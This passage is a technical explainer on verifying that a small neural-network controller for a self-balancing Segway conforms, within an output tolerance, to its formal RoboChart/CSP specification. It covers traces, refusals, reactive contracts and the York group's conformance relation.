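# Conformance within a tolerance between a neural-network controller and a formal robot specification

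## Why can a neural controller not simply be required to match its specification exactly?

A robot controller is software that turns sensor readings into motor commands, usually many times a second. In most robots, an engineer wrote the controller as a set of formulas and rules. A neural controller does the same job with a trained neural network, a function whose numerical settings come from fitting it to examples. When a network replaces conventional software, an obvious standard of correctness is that it should do what the old controller did. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, calls the exact version of this standard refinement. One component refines another if everything it can do is something the other could also do.

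A network that imitates a controller will nearly always fail to match it exactly, even when the robot drives well, because the network's outputs differ slightly from the controller's. A group at the University of York has proposed a looser relation, conformance within a tolerance, which accepts the network if its outputs stay close enough. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock published a first version in 2023 in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*. The specification, S, is the conventional controller in a formal model, and N is the network that must match it.

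### The Segway and its angle controller

The York group's running example is a two-wheeled Segway that has to keep itself upright. In *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023), the robot carries an inertial measurement unit (accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers that measure tilt) and a magnetic sensor on each wheel that measures its speed. Three small controllers use these readings. One corrects the tilt, another the forward speed and another the rotation. A main program combines their outputs and sets the two motors. If the robot leans beyond a fixed limit, the program stops both motors.

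The York group replaces only the angle controller, the one that corrects the tilt. It takes two numbers, the error (how far the robot leans from upright) and the change in error (how fast the lean is growing), and returns

output = P × error + D × change in error

where P and D are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term drives the wheels harder the further the robot leans. The second reacts to the speed of the fall, since a robot that is tipping over quickly needs more correction than one that leans just as far but is already coming back up. Engineers call this a PD controller, for "proportional" and "derivative". With P = 0.88 and D = 0.1, values picked purely for illustration, an error of 0.52 and a change of 0.424 give 0.4576 + 0.0424 = 0.500. The controller keeps no memory from one cycle to the next, so the same two inputs always produce the same output.

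### Why replace a controller that works?

Engineers use neural networks as controllers mostly for speed and memory. Attala and colleagues put time and space efficiency first, and add that networks adapt well to new data and new surroundings. The clearest example in Attala's thesis is an airborne collision avoidance system that originally relied on a large look-up table. The network that later replaced the table had comparable, slightly better accuracy, ran faster and needed a thousandth of the storage, because it stores only its parameters.

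In *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024) list reasons for and against using neural networks to control robots. Networks can learn non-linear relations from data, take in many sensor channels at once, and run on parallel hardware such as graphics processors, which helps when commands must arrive quickly. However, training needs a lot of data, the resulting controller may be unstable, what it has learned is hard to explain, and there are concerns about correctness and safety. They note that, in practice, many robots are hybrids that use conventional software for task planning and safety-critical operations, and networks for particular modules.

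Replacing the Segway's angle controller with a neural network saves no time or storage. The controller's formula takes two multiplications and an addition, while the network in Attala's thesis takes three multiplications, three additions and two comparisons. Attala wanted to show how a network fits into a larger system, and a formula short enough to check by hand is an advantage for that purpose.

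### What a small ReLU network computes

A network of this kind consists of nodes in layers. Each node multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through an activation function. The York group uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x). It keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, which makes such networks easier to analyse than those with smoothly curved activation functions.

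An example in the 2024 talk by Attala and colleagues uses a single node to control a robot that has to hold its speed on a slope. A sensor reports the gradient as a voltage between 0 and 1, and the motor takes up to 6 volts but needs at least 1 to start moving. A weight of 5 and a bias of 1 convert the sensor's range to the motor's. For a reading of 0.4, the node computes 5 × 0.4 + 1 = 3, ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the motor gets 3 volts.

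Attala's network for the Segway is barely larger. It has two inputs, one hidden node and one output node, and five trained numbers determine everything it does:

hidden = max(0, 1.22838 × error + 0.132874 × change + 0.125424)

output = max(0, 0.744636 × hidden − 0.107753)

For the same inputs as before, on a scale from 0 to 1, the hidden node gives 0.6388 + 0.0563 + 0.1254 = 0.8205. The output node multiplies that by 0.744636 and subtracts 0.1078 to give 0.503, whereas the formula gave 0.500.

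Multiplying out the two lines shows that, as long as neither maximum takes effect, the network computes roughly 0.915 × error + 0.099 × change − 0.014. Its coefficients differ slightly from those in the formula, and it adds a small constant. Other values of P and D would change the size of the gap but could not remove it, because the formula has no constant term.

A network reproduces the formula exactly for inputs between 0 and 1 if its hidden node has the weights P and D and no bias, and its output node has a weight of 1 and no bias. Training doesn't reach these exact weights, because it adjusts them step by step to shrink the total error over a set of examples and stops once that error falls below a chosen threshold. It can also get stuck in a local minimum, as Attala points out, so repeated runs may give different results. If the old controller's response were a smooth curve, even ideal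 training would not produce an exact match, because a ReLU network can only join straight pieces together.

### RoboChart and CSP

To check whether N matches S, we must describe both in the same mathematical terms. According to Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), roboticists often sketch a controller as a state machine with no precise meaning, discuss its timing in ordinary language, and then adjust the code ad hoc when the real robot behaves differently from the simulation. Their remedy is RoboChart, a diagrammatic language that resembles those sketches but gives every diagram a formal meaning.

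In RoboChart, a module models a robot's complete control software. It contains a robotic platform, which represents the hardware and lists only the features the software can use, and one or more controllers. State machines normally define the controllers' behaviour. In the Segway module, the platform offers events such as *angle*, which carries a tilt reading, and operations such as *setLeftMotorSpeed*. One controller contains the main balancing program and the speed and rotation parts. The angle controller is a separate block with three connections. It receives the error and its change through *anewError* and *adiff*, and sends its result through *angleOutputE*. The York extension of RoboChart allows a neural network to fill that block. Because the network has the same three connections, the state machines around it stay the same.

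The language is currently used for messier machines than this one. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems including a robot that removes screws and a safety monitor for an autonomous underwater vehicle.

RoboChart diagrams get their meaning by translation into CSP, short for Communicating Sequential Processes, a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1978. CSP describes a component, or process, entirely by its dealings with its surroundings. The unit is the event, one communication of a value on a named channel, such as angleOutputE.0.5. A trace is the sequence of events so far. In one cycle with the inputs above, the angle controller passes through four traces:

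- ⟨⟩ (nothing has happened yet)
- ⟨anewError.0.52⟩
- ⟨anewError.0.52, adiff.0.424⟩
- ⟨anewError.0.52, adiff.0.424, angleOutputE.0.500⟩

Traces alone don't show whether a process is about to produce an output or is stuck. CSP therefore also records refusals, the events a waiting process will not take part in next. The events it will take part in are its acceptances. At the start of a cycle, the angle controller accepts *anewError* with any value and refuses everything else. Once it has both inputs, it accepts only *angleOutputE.0.500* and refuses all other events, including *angleOutputE.0.501*.

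### Refinement on two tiny processes

N refines S, written S ⊑ N, if every trace of N is also a trace of S and if, after any trace, N can refuse only what S could have refused at the same point. (The fullest version of the definition also deals with livelock, endless internal activity with no visible event, which is not where networks run into trouble.) A toy specification makes this concrete:

SPEC = tilt → (motor.1 → SPEC ⊓ motor.2 → SPEC)

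The arrow means "and then", and the symbol ⊓ means that the process itself is free to pick either side. After each *tilt*, then, the motor must receive a 1 or a 2, and SPEC leaves open which. Now compare two candidates:

GOOD = tilt → motor.1 → GOOD

BAD = tilt → motor.3 → BAD

GOOD refines SPEC because it always sends a 1, which SPEC permits, and an implementation may settle a choice that its specification left open. BAD does not refine SPEC, because ⟨tilt, motor.3⟩ is not a trace of SPEC. A process that accepted *tilt* and then did nothing would also fail, even though SPEC permits both of its traces, ⟨⟩ and ⟨tilt⟩. After *tilt*, it would refuse motor.1 and motor.2 together, while SPEC may refuse either of them but not both.

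Refinement is attractive because any property that holds of every behaviour of S also holds of every behaviour of N, so nobody has to prove it again for the new component. It suits changes that rearrange software and leave the numerical values unchanged. Attala made such a change to the Segway model by turning the angle controller from an operation that the main program calls into a separate component running in parallel. The old and new versions refine each other.

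### 0.503 instead of 0.500

If the network replaces the angle controller, the third event of the cycle becomes angleOutputE.0.503. No trace of S contains that event after those two inputs. The refusals also differ, because N refuses angleOutputE.0.500, the only event that S offers at that point. Refinement therefore fails, and it would fail even if the network and the angle controller differed on only this pair of inputs. With the illustrative P and D, they agree only along one line of inputs and at zero.

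CSP has no notion of nearness between events, so the refinement test treats angleOutputE.0.500 and angleOutputE.0.503 as two different events, just as it does motor.1 and motor.3. A network that output 50 would get the same verdict as one that output 0.503. Yet an engineer may well not care about the smaller deviation, which is 0.6 per cent of the command and probably less than the unevenness of the floor contributes. Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, call refinement by itself "inadequate" for reasoning about networks, because network outputs can have an error.

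Using coarser numbers is one way to get an exact match. In an early check, Attala and colleagues compared S with a discretised network, whose values come from a finite set, and a model checker (a program that explores every state of a model) confirmed refinement in both directions. This was a useful test of their CSP model of the network, but rounding is a poor definition of "close enough". To one decimal place, 0.549 and 0.551 round to 0.5 and 0.6 and count as different although they are only 0.002 apart, while 0.451 and 0.549 both round to 0.5 and count as equal.

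Another option is to loosen S by hand. A specification may leave choices open, as SPEC did, so an engineer could rewrite the angle controller to permit any output between 0.49 and 0.51 where it now requires 0.500. The York proposal in effect loosens every output by the same amount, without changing the original model. A network is acceptable if, for every input, each of its outputs lies within a fixed distance ε of a value that the specification allows for that input. The group writes this as N conf(ε) S, which holds when N refines the version of S whose output values may each vary by up to ε.

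The engineer chooses the tolerance, ε, to suit the system. For example, the York group's proof for the Segway uses 0.085. With the illustrative constants, a tolerance of 0.01 covers the gap of 0.003 between 0.500 and 0.503, but the network still fails to conform because at an error of 1 and a change of 0 the formula gives 0.880 and the network gives 0.900. That gap of about 0.020 is the largest anywhere in the range from 0 to 1, so the network conforms within a tolerance of 0.025.

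The tolerance ε applies only to output values. Inputs and the order of events must match exactly, so a network that produced an output before receiving the change in error would fail to conform for any ε.

The relation compares the outputs of N and S on the same inputs. It does not measure how far the tilts of two Segways, one under each controller, drift apart as small differences in the motor commands add up, or test whether S is a good controller. With a bad enough value of P, S lets the Segway fall over, but a network that matches S to within 0.001 still conforms at that tolerance.

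## How is a neural network described as a process with traces?

Conformance compares the events of N with the events of S, but a trained network is a list of weights and biases and has no events of its own. The York group therefore writes the network in CSP as well, as a process that receives inputs and sends outputs on named channels. The node that holds a robot's speed on a slope, with its weight of 5 and bias of 1, makes the simplest example. In the notation that Attala and colleagues used in their 2024 talk, it becomes

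layerRes.0.1?x → layerRes.1.1!ReLU(5 × x + 1) → Skip

A question mark means receiving a value (named x in the rest of the line), an exclamation mark means sending one, and Skip means finishing. The channel *layerRes* carries all values between layers. The first number after its name is the layer the value comes from, and the second is the node. Layer 0 is reserved for the network's inputs. For a reading of 0.4, the trace is ⟨layerRes.0.1.(0.4), layerRes.1.1.3⟩, where the last number in each event is the value.

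### Nodes and layers

The 2023 model by Attala and colleagues represents a node with several inputs as a group of processes. For each input, one process receives a value from the previous layer, multiplies it by the connection's weight, and sends the product on a private channel, *nodeOut*. Another process, the collator, receives the products one at a time and keeps a running total. Once it has them all, it adds the bias, applies ReLU and sends the result on *layerRes*.

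The nodes of a layer run in parallel. A CSP event can have more than two participants, so a single event on layerRes.0.1 delivers the first input to every node in layer 1 at once. Apart from sharing inputs, the nodes of a layer do not interact. Neighbouring layers also connect through shared events, with one layer sending a result and the next receiving it in the same event. When every node has finished, the process starts again with fresh inputs, and it terminates only when the rest of the robot's software does.

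The formula printed in 2023 has an index error. As written, node 1 would receive only input 1, and node 2 only input 2. The 2024 talk gives the correct version.

### From eleven events to three

To illustrate the traces, Attala and colleagues use a network with two inputs and a first layer of two nodes, one more node than in the Segway's network. Both inputs are 1 and all weights are 0.5. The biases are 0.75 for the first node and 0.8 for the second, so the nodes compute 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75 and 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.80. Their example stops there, but adding an output node with weights of 0.5 and no bias, values chosen here for illustration, completes the cycle with 0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × 1.80 = 1.775.

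In full, the cycle consists of eleven events. They can occur in this order:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| layerRes.0.1.1 | Both first-layer nodes receive the first input |
| layerRes.0.2.1 | Both first-layer nodes receive the second input |
| nodeOut.1.1.2.(0.5) | Node 1 weights the second input |
| nodeOut.1.1.1.(0.5) | Node 1 weights the first input |
| nodeOut.1.2.2.(0.5) | Node 2 weights the second input |
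| nodeOut.1.2.1.(0.5) | Node 2 weights the first input |
| layerRes.1.1.(1.75) | Node 1 sends its result |
| layerRes.1.2.(1.80) | Node 2 sends its result |
| nodeOut.2.1.2.(0.90) | The output node weights 1.80 |
| nodeOut.2.1.1.(0.875) | The output node weights 1.75 |
| layerRes.2.1.(1.775) | The output node sends the network's output |

(The last input comes first within each node because the 2023 collator counts down.)

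S has no counterpart for most of these events, since a PD formula has no nodes. The York group removes them with CSP's hiding operator. A hidden event still takes place, but it needs no partner outside the process and leaves no mark on the trace. Each node hides its own *nodeOut* events, which leaves the five *layerRes* events in the table: the two inputs, the first-layer results 1.75 and 1.80, and the output 1.775. The first four of these make up the trace printed in 2023. The network as a whole then hides every event on *layerRes* except those of layer 0 and the last layer:

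⟨layerRes.0.1.1, layerRes.0.2.1, layerRes.2.1.(1.775)⟩

Finally, the model renames the remaining events to match the connections in RoboChart. In the Segway's block, they would become anewError.1, adiff.1 and angleOutputE.(1.775). To the rest of the software, the events would have the same names and order whether a formula or a network had produced them.

A one-line process that takes two inputs and then sends some function of them would have the same visible traces. The York group still models every node, because engineers often run a network's nodes in parallel for speed, and a model with parallel nodes covers such implementations. Attala and colleagues add in their 2025 paper that CSP was devised for networks of processes, so the same style of model should suit other kinds of neural network.

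### Why the order of the internal steps does not matter

The table gives only one of many possible orders of events. The two first-layer nodes contribute three events each, and these six events can interleave in 20 ways. If the network's output depended on which node finished first, it would not be a function of the inputs alone.

Hiding can cause this problem in other processes. Suppose a process performs either *fast* and then motor.1, or *slow* and then motor.2, depending on which event its surroundings offer. If *fast* and *slow* are hidden, the motor receives a 1 or a 2, but the visible events don't determine which. The process has become nondeterministic, because in a deterministic process the trace so far always determines which events the process will accept next.

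A neural network avoids the problem because no node chooses between its inputs. Each node waits for one value from every connection and then computes a fixed function of them all, so a late value delays the result without changing it. In their 2024 talk, Attala and colleagues derive further properties from the network's one-way flow of data. The network cannot deadlock, because values only move forward and no two nodes can be waiting for each other. It also cannot diverge. In the example, each cycle has eight hidden events, and then the output must appear.

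Since all orders lead to the same output, a proof can use whichever is most convenient. Attala defines a sequential version of the network that takes the inputs in order and then works through the nodes one by one, layer by layer. The fixed order of inputs also makes the comparison with S possible. The original network process can accept *adiff* before *anewError*, so it has the trace ⟨adiff.0.424⟩, which the angle controller does not have. A wrapper that feeds the inputs to the network in a fixed order removes such traces without changing the outputs.

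Attala used FDR, the standard model checker for CSP, to prove that the sequential and parallel versions are equivalent for "a variety of input and layer sizes". The proof covers only the sizes checked, but the argument from the flow of data applies to every size and is simple enough that the equivalence seems unlikely to fail in a larger network.

### Checking the model with FDR and Java

According to the University of Oxford's *FDR Documentation*, FDR loads processes written in a machine-readable form of CSP, checks assertions about them, and helps the user debug any that fail. The York group used FDR for the early check in which S and a discretised network refined each other. The CSP for S came from RoboTool, the software for drawing and checking RoboChart models.

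A discretised network can be very different from the trained one. In the version that Attala traces event by event, every weight is 1 and every bias is 0, so the network adds its two inputs. For non-negative inputs, a PD controller with P = D = 1 does the same, so an exact match is possible. A check with settings like these can catch a mistake in the order of events, the hiding or the renaming, but it doesn't test the accuracy of the trained weights.

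FDR needs discrete values because it treats each value on a channel as a separate event and explores the states that follow. If inputs between 0 and 1 have two decimal places, each can take 101 values, so the Segway's two inputs have 10,201 combinations and ten such inputs would have more than 10²⁰. A single real-valued input has infinitely many values. The CSP that RoboTool generates avoids this by bounding its basic types, as *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) mentions. For neural networks, Attala and colleagues concluded in 2025 that FDR was unsuitable because it cannot handle real numbers and a feasible check requires "a severe abstraction".

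To test the model with realistic numbers, Attala also wrote it in Java with JCSP, a library that provides CSP's processes and channels. The Java program has the same structure as the CSP model, with a process object for each weight and each collator, but uses ordinary floating-point numbers. In the CSP model, a result goes to all nodes of the next layer at once. A JCSP event joins exactly one sender and one receiver, so the Java collator sends its result once for each of those nodes. Attala used FDR to confirm, on a system with three senders, that this replacement behaves the same way.

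Attala then ran the Java version against separate implementations of the same network in C++ and Python, on 30,000 test values spread evenly over the input range. The largest difference was 0.000001, which Attala attributes to the lower precision of the C++ version and to differences between compilers. So the connected small processes compute the same outputs as an ordinary implementation of the network, at least at the tested points. All three programs implement N, so the differences between them don't measure the distance between N and S.

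### The contract of one cycle

The York group uses logic, instead of exploring states, to make statements about all real inputs. It translates each process into a reactive contract, which sets out conditions on the process's trace and refusals. The variables in these conditions can stand for any real number, so one algebraic argument can cover every value. The contracts come from Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), a framework in which Tony Hoare and He Jifeng described many kinds of program as logical statements about what an observer could record.

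A reactive contract has three parts:

[ precondition ⊢ waiting condition | final condition ]

The precondition states when the process is safe from divergence. A network never diverges, so its precondition is simply "true".

The waiting condition, which the York papers call the pericondition, applies whenever the process is waiting for its next event. While inputs are missing, the trace consists of the inputs received so far, and the network does not refuse the next one. Once all inputs are in, the trace also contains the results of the nodes that have finished, and the network does not refuse the result of the next node. After ⟨layerRes.0.1.1, layerRes.0.2.1, layerRes.1.1.(1.75)⟩, for example, the next event is layerRes.1.2.(1.80). Attala defines a function, *layeroutput*, that builds these traces by taking the complete trace up to the previous layer and appending the results of the current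 layer's nodes one at a time. It calculates each result from the weights, the bias and the previous layer's values.

The final condition gives the trace of the completed cycle. In the example, this trace has five *layerRes* events and ends with 1.775.

These contracts still include the events between layers, which S does not have, so the York group has to hide them again. The theory of reactive contracts had no general definition of hiding at the time, so Attala defined it only for contracts that follow the pattern for neural networks. This definition is enough for this purpose but would not work for other kinds of component.

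### The contract of the specification

The contract of S has the same form, and its precondition is also "true". It differs in how it ties outputs to inputs. The network's contract calculates each output from the weights and biases. The specification's contract uses a predicate p, a condition that a combination of inputs and outputs either meets or does not. For the angle controller, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and output y, p is

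y = P × x₁ + D × x₂

Its contract allows any trace ⟨anewError.x₁, adiff.x₂, angleOutputE.y⟩ whose values satisfy p, along with the waiting states on the way there. With the illustrative constants P = 0.88 and D = 0.1, the two contracts compare as follows once the network's internal events are hidden:

| Trace so far in the cycle | N accepts next | S accepts next |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟩ | *anewError* | *anewError* |
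| ⟨anewError.0.52⟩ | *adiff* | *adiff* |
| ⟨anewError.0.52, adiff.0.424⟩ | angleOutputE.0.503 | angleOutputE.0.500 |

The final conditions differ in the same place, since the completed traces end with 0.503 and 0.500.

This p allows one output for each pair of inputs, but p can also allow more than one. For example, if a controller steers a robot around obstacles and one lies straight ahead, the engineer may not mind which way the robot turns, and p could allow both −30 and 30 degrees. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so it would produce only one of the two, which an implementation is allowed to do. An output of 0 would still be wrong, even though it is the average of the two correct outputs.

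### Why the specification must be cyclic and memoryless

The pattern for S only fits a cyclic memoryless controller, which repeatedly takes all its inputs and then gives all its outputs, and remembers nothing between cycles. This restriction comes from the feed-forward network, in which values only move from one layer to the next. The network cannot send any output before it has all its inputs, and it cannot take another input partway through its outputs. It also keeps nothing from one cycle to the next, so it cannot match a controller with memory, which may respond differently to the same inputs at different times.

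The Segway's main program is not a cyclic memoryless component. In Attala's account, it reads different sensors at different points, waits for replies from the other components, and counts cycles because the speed and rotation controllers run only on some of them. The angle controller qualifies once it is a separate component. RoboStar, the York group's research centre, publishes both the model in which the controllers run in parallel and the model that contains the neural network. If a robot's software has no cyclic memoryless component, Attala's method requires the engineer to restructure the model first, by steps that preserve refinement, until it has one.

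The restriction also shortens the proof. Every cycle starts afresh, so a result about a single cycle holds for the endless loop, and the York group only has to compare the contracts of one cycle.

### Normalised inputs and outputs

In the 2023 model, the network works directly with the numbers that the robot's software sends. Engineers usually train a network on normalised data, with every input scaled to a common range such as 0 to 1. Attala and colleagues added normalisation to the model in 2025. Each network block now lists the range of every input and output, as well as the range that the network uses internally. RoboTool checks that each input and output has one range and that the maximum of each range is greater than its minimum.

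A new part of the process, the Interpreter, sits between the network and the rest of the software. It receives the inputs in any order, scales them, and passes them to layer 0. It then converts the network's output back to the software's range and sends it on. For instance, if tilt errors run from −30 to 30 degrees and the network uses values from 0 to 1, a reading of 15 degrees becomes (15 + 30) ÷ 60 = 0.75. If motor commands run from −100 to 100, an output of 0.75 becomes a command of 50.

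Scaling also changes the size of deviations. With a range of −100 to 100, a difference of 0.003 inside the network becomes 0.6 in the motor command, so a tolerance means little without a stated scale. In general, Attala and colleagues scale the output back before comparing it with S. For the Segway, they assume that the network and the angle controller share the scale from 0 to 1, and their tolerance of 0.085 refers to that scale.

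### Generated models and remaining manual steps

In 2023, the York group wrote the CSP for its network by hand. By 2025, RoboTool could generate the CSP and a version in Circus, a language that combines CSP with Z, a notation for describing data. Ten rules define the translation into Circus. The processes for a hidden layer, a node, a single connection and a collator are the same for every network. The translations differ mainly in the number of layers and nodes, the weights, the biases and the ranges.

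The Circus model is then encoded in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Attala and colleagues built an encoding called IsaCircus for this purpose. It declares that the channel *adiff*, for example, carries real numbers, and it defines ReLU as a function on real numbers, so the restriction that ruled out FDR no longer applies.

IsaCircus represents the network as a set of communicating processes, but the proof of conformance needs reactive contracts. Attala and colleagues described the automatic translation from one to the other as "in progress". Until it exists, a person has to make sure that the contract matches the generated model. This manual step can introduce errors like the wrong index in the 2023 CSP.

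Vehicle is a language for specifying, training and verifying neural components. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* presents an extension that automatically translates Vehicle specifications for Isabelle and three other provers. The York group instead translates a model of the network itself, including the order in which the network communicates with the rest of the robot's software.

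## How is a tolerance on one number extended to whole traces?

The contracts of N and S describe what each process has done so far and which events it accepts next. To compare them with a tolerance, the York group defines closeness for whole traces and for sets of accepted events, basing both definitions on the closeness of two numbers.

### One output

If S requires an output of y, a tolerance of ε allows N to output any number from y − ε to y + ε.

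The examples below use the constants P = 2 and D = 1 for the angle controller, which make the arithmetic easier than 0.88 and 0.1. The tolerance is 0.085, as in the York group's proof for the Segway. For an error of 0.2 and a change of 0.1, S outputs 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. N may output anything from 0.415 to 0.585, so 0.56 passes and 0.60 fails.

The interval is equally wide for every output, even a small one. When S outputs 0.05, N may output anything from −0.035 to 0.135. If the sign sets the direction of the wheels, N may drive them slowly backwards when S drives them slowly forwards.

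When S allows several outputs for the same inputs, each one gets its own interval. In the example of the controller that may steer either −30 or 30 degrees around an obstacle straight ahead, a tolerance of 5 degrees lets N steer between −35 and −25 degrees or between 25 and 35. Steering 0 degrees, into the obstacle, still fails. At a tolerance of 30 degrees, the intervals meet at 0, so a network that drives straight into the obstacle passes. For a specification with separate options, the tolerance has to stay well below half the distance between them.

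### Sequences of events

A trace contains both inputs and outputs, and only the outputs should have a tolerance. Attala therefore sorts the events of a process into a set I of inputs and a set O of outputs, which the engineer has to specify for each process. The function *ev* gives an event's channel, and *value* gives the number it carries. For angleOutputE.0.56, these are *angleOutputE* and 0.56.

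The relation seqapprox(ε), short for "sequence approximation", compares two sequences of events, t and s. It holds if they have the same length and, at every position i,

- if t(i) is an input, then s(i) = t(i)
- if t(i) is an output, then ev(s(i)) = ev(t(i)), and value(s(i)) = value(t(i)) + r for some r between −ε and ε

Attala's version first removes from t any event that is neither an input nor an output. The trace of a cycle contains no such events once the model has hidden the network's internal events.

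Another way to picture the relation is to take a trace of S and replace each output value with its interval:

⟨anewError.0.2, adiff.0.1, angleOutputE.[0.415, 0.585]⟩

A trace of N approximates the trace of S if it has the same inputs in the same positions and each output falls within the interval at its position.

The same works over several cycles. Suppose that in the second cycle the error is 0.3 and the change is again 0.1, so that S outputs 0.7. Over the two cycles, S has the trace

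⟨anewError.0.2, adiff.0.1, angleOutputE.0.5, anewError.0.3, adiff.0.1, angleOutputE.0.7⟩

and the intervals for the two outputs run from 0.415 to 0.585 and from 0.615 to 0.785. The table compares some other sequences with this trace.

| How the sequence differs from the trace of S | Smallest tolerance at which it passes |
|---|---|
| The outputs are 0.56 and 0.77 | 0.07 |
| The outputs are 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.10 |
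| The first event is anewError.0.21 | None |
| The first output is on a channel called *motor* | None |
| The first output is missing | None |
| *adiff* comes before *anewError* in the first cycle | None |

With a tolerance of 0.085, only the sequence in the first row passes. The second would pass with a slightly larger tolerance, but the other four fail however large ε is. For example, the sequence with a missing output has only five events, and its third event is an input where S has an output. Traces record the order of events but not their timing, so a late output doesn't count as a deviation. A tolerance in time would need a different relation.

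The tolerance applies only to outputs, so anewError.0.21 is rejected even though it is only 0.01 away from anewError.0.2. An output is right or wrong only for particular inputs. S outputs 0.60 when the error is 0.25 and the change is 0.1. If inputs could vary too, an output of 0.60 from N for an error of 0.2 and a change of 0.1 could be accepted because it matches that other trace, and N and S would no longer be compared on the same readings.

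### Errors do not add up

The outputs in the first row of the table deviate by 0.06 and 0.07, or 0.13 in total. This is more than the tolerance of 0.085, but the sequence still passes because the tolerance applies to each output separately. Attala proves a lemma that, for two sequences of outputs with the same length and the same channels, seqapprox(ε) is equivalent to checking the difference at each position separately.

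Whether a trace conforms depends only on its largest single deviation. Over 1,000 cycles, the deviations could add up to 85 without breaking a tolerance of 0.085. But a trace with 999 perfect outputs and one that is off by 0.10 fails, even though its average deviation is 0.0001.

This suits a controller without memory, since an earlier deviation doesn't change the correct output for the current inputs.

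Because the allowances are separate, N's output can also vary more from cycle to cycle than S's. If the error rises from 0.2 to 0.201 while the change stays at 0.1, S's output rises from 0.500 to 0.502. N may output 0.58 in the first cycle and 0.42 in the second. Both values are within 0.085 of the correct ones, but N lowers the command by 0.16 where S raises it by 0.002. In general, N's step from one output to the next can differ from S's by up to 2ε.

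### Acceptances

As in ordinary refinement, comparing traces is not enough. If a broken network takes both inputs and then stops, all its traces are also traces of S, so it would pass even with a tolerance of zero, although it would never send the motors a command. The definition must compare acceptances too, but an exact comparison would also reject a working network that is about to output 0.56 where S outputs 0.5.

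The relation setapprox(ε), short for "set approximation", therefore applies the tolerance to acceptances as well. It compares two sets of events, A and B, and holds if they have the same size and, for every event e in A,

- if e is an input, then e is also in B
- if e is an output, then B contains an event on the same channel whose value is within ε of the value of e

In the example, N and S accept the same events until both inputs have arrived. N then accepts {angleOutputE.0.56} and S accepts {angleOutputE.0.5}, and these sets are close enough at a tolerance of 0.085. The broken network accepts no events at that point, so its set has the wrong size at any tolerance. A network that skipped its output and waited for the next reading would also fail, because it would accept *anewError* at a point where S does not.

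The formula in Attala's thesis mistakenly joins the conditions for e with "if and only if", where the formula for seqapprox(ε) has "if ... then". Read literally, the first condition would be that e is in B exactly when e is an input. The output angleOutputE.0.5 could then not be in B, so the set {angleOutputE.0.5} would not approximate itself. The version given here matches Attala's explanation in words and is consistent with a lemma in the thesis that any set of inputs and outputs approximates itself.

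### Processes

In 2023, Attala and colleagues combined the two relations into a definition of conformance. With N for the network and S for the specification, it is

N conf(ε) S ⇔ (∃ s, a • tt seqapprox(ε) s ∧ (αS \ ref′) setapprox(ε) a ∧ S[s, αS \ a / tt, ref′]) ⊑ N

The symbols come from the theory of reactive contracts:

- tt is the trace so far, and ref′ is the set of events that the process refuses next.
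- αS is the set of all events of S, and the backslash means "without", so αS \ ref′ is the set of events that the process accepts.
- S[s, αS \ a / tt, ref′] is the contract of S with s in place of the trace and αS \ a in place of the refusals. It describes S after the trace s, when it accepts the events in a.

N must refine the expression in the large brackets, which is a loosened version of S. This means that N conforms to S within ε if, whatever N does, S could have done something close to it. For every trace that N can produce, and the events that N accepts at that point, there must be a trace s within ε of N's trace and a set a within ε of N's acceptances, such that S can produce s and then accept the events in a. In their 2024 talk, Attala and colleagues describe s as an approximation of traces and a as an approximation of acceptances.

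In the running example, N and S differ at two points. After both inputs, N has the trace ⟨anewError.0.2, adiff.0.1⟩ and accepts angleOutputE.0.56. At this point, s can be the same trace and a can be {angleOutputE.0.5}. After the output, N's trace ends with angleOutputE.0.56, and s is the trace that ends with angleOutputE.0.5 instead. S allows both, so N passes. If N output 0.60 instead, no suitable a would exist, because S accepts only angleOutputE.0.5 after these inputs, which is 0.10 away.

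In the 2023 paper, "there exist" (∃) comes before the whole refinement, so a single s and a single a would have to match every trace of N. That can't be the intention, since each trace needs its own match. In a proof in the thesis, Attala moves the quantifier inside the specification, as in the formula above.

If exact equality replaced seqapprox(ε) and setapprox(ε), s would be the trace of N and a its acceptances. The loosened version of S would be S itself, and the definition would become ordinary refinement.

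### Several outputs in one cycle

Under the definition, a single behaviour of S must be close to the whole behaviour of N, which matters when a controller has several outputs. Suppose that S sets the speeds of two wheels and may choose either 0.4 for both or 0.6 for both. A network that sends 0.4 to the left wheel and 0.6 to the right uses only values that S allows, but it fails at a tolerance of 0.085. Each of S's choices differs from the network's output by 0.2 on one wheel, so the network would need a tolerance of at least 0.2.

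When S keeps two outputs equal, conformance within ε still allows N's outputs to differ by up to 2ε. If S sends 0.5 to both wheels, N may send 0.42 to the left and 0.58 to the right. Each speed is within 0.085 of the correct one, but the two differ by 0.16, so a robot that S would drive straight ahead turns. If the difference between the wheels matters more than their speeds, an engineer could have the controller output the average speed and the difference instead, so that the tolerance applies directly to the difference.

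Conformance also has a direction. A network that always steers 30 degrees around the obstacle conforms to a specification that allows −30 or 30. The specification does not conform to the network at any tolerance below 60 degrees, because it may steer to the side that the network never chooses. (The relation isn't transitive either, since the deviations in two successive comparisons can add up.)

### Naming the channels that may vary

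The 2023 definition gives a tolerance to every output. In 2025, Attala and colleagues replaced it with a more general one:

N conf(ε, tc) S ⇔ Approx(ε, tc) S ⊑ N

Here tc is a set of channels. Approx(ε, tc) S is a copy of S that is less strict on those channels. Wherever S can communicate a value on a channel in tc, the copy can communicate any value up to ε away from it. On all other channels, it behaves exactly like S. (The York papers call the two processes P and Q, and the formal definitions of 2023 and 2025 use the letters the opposite way round.)

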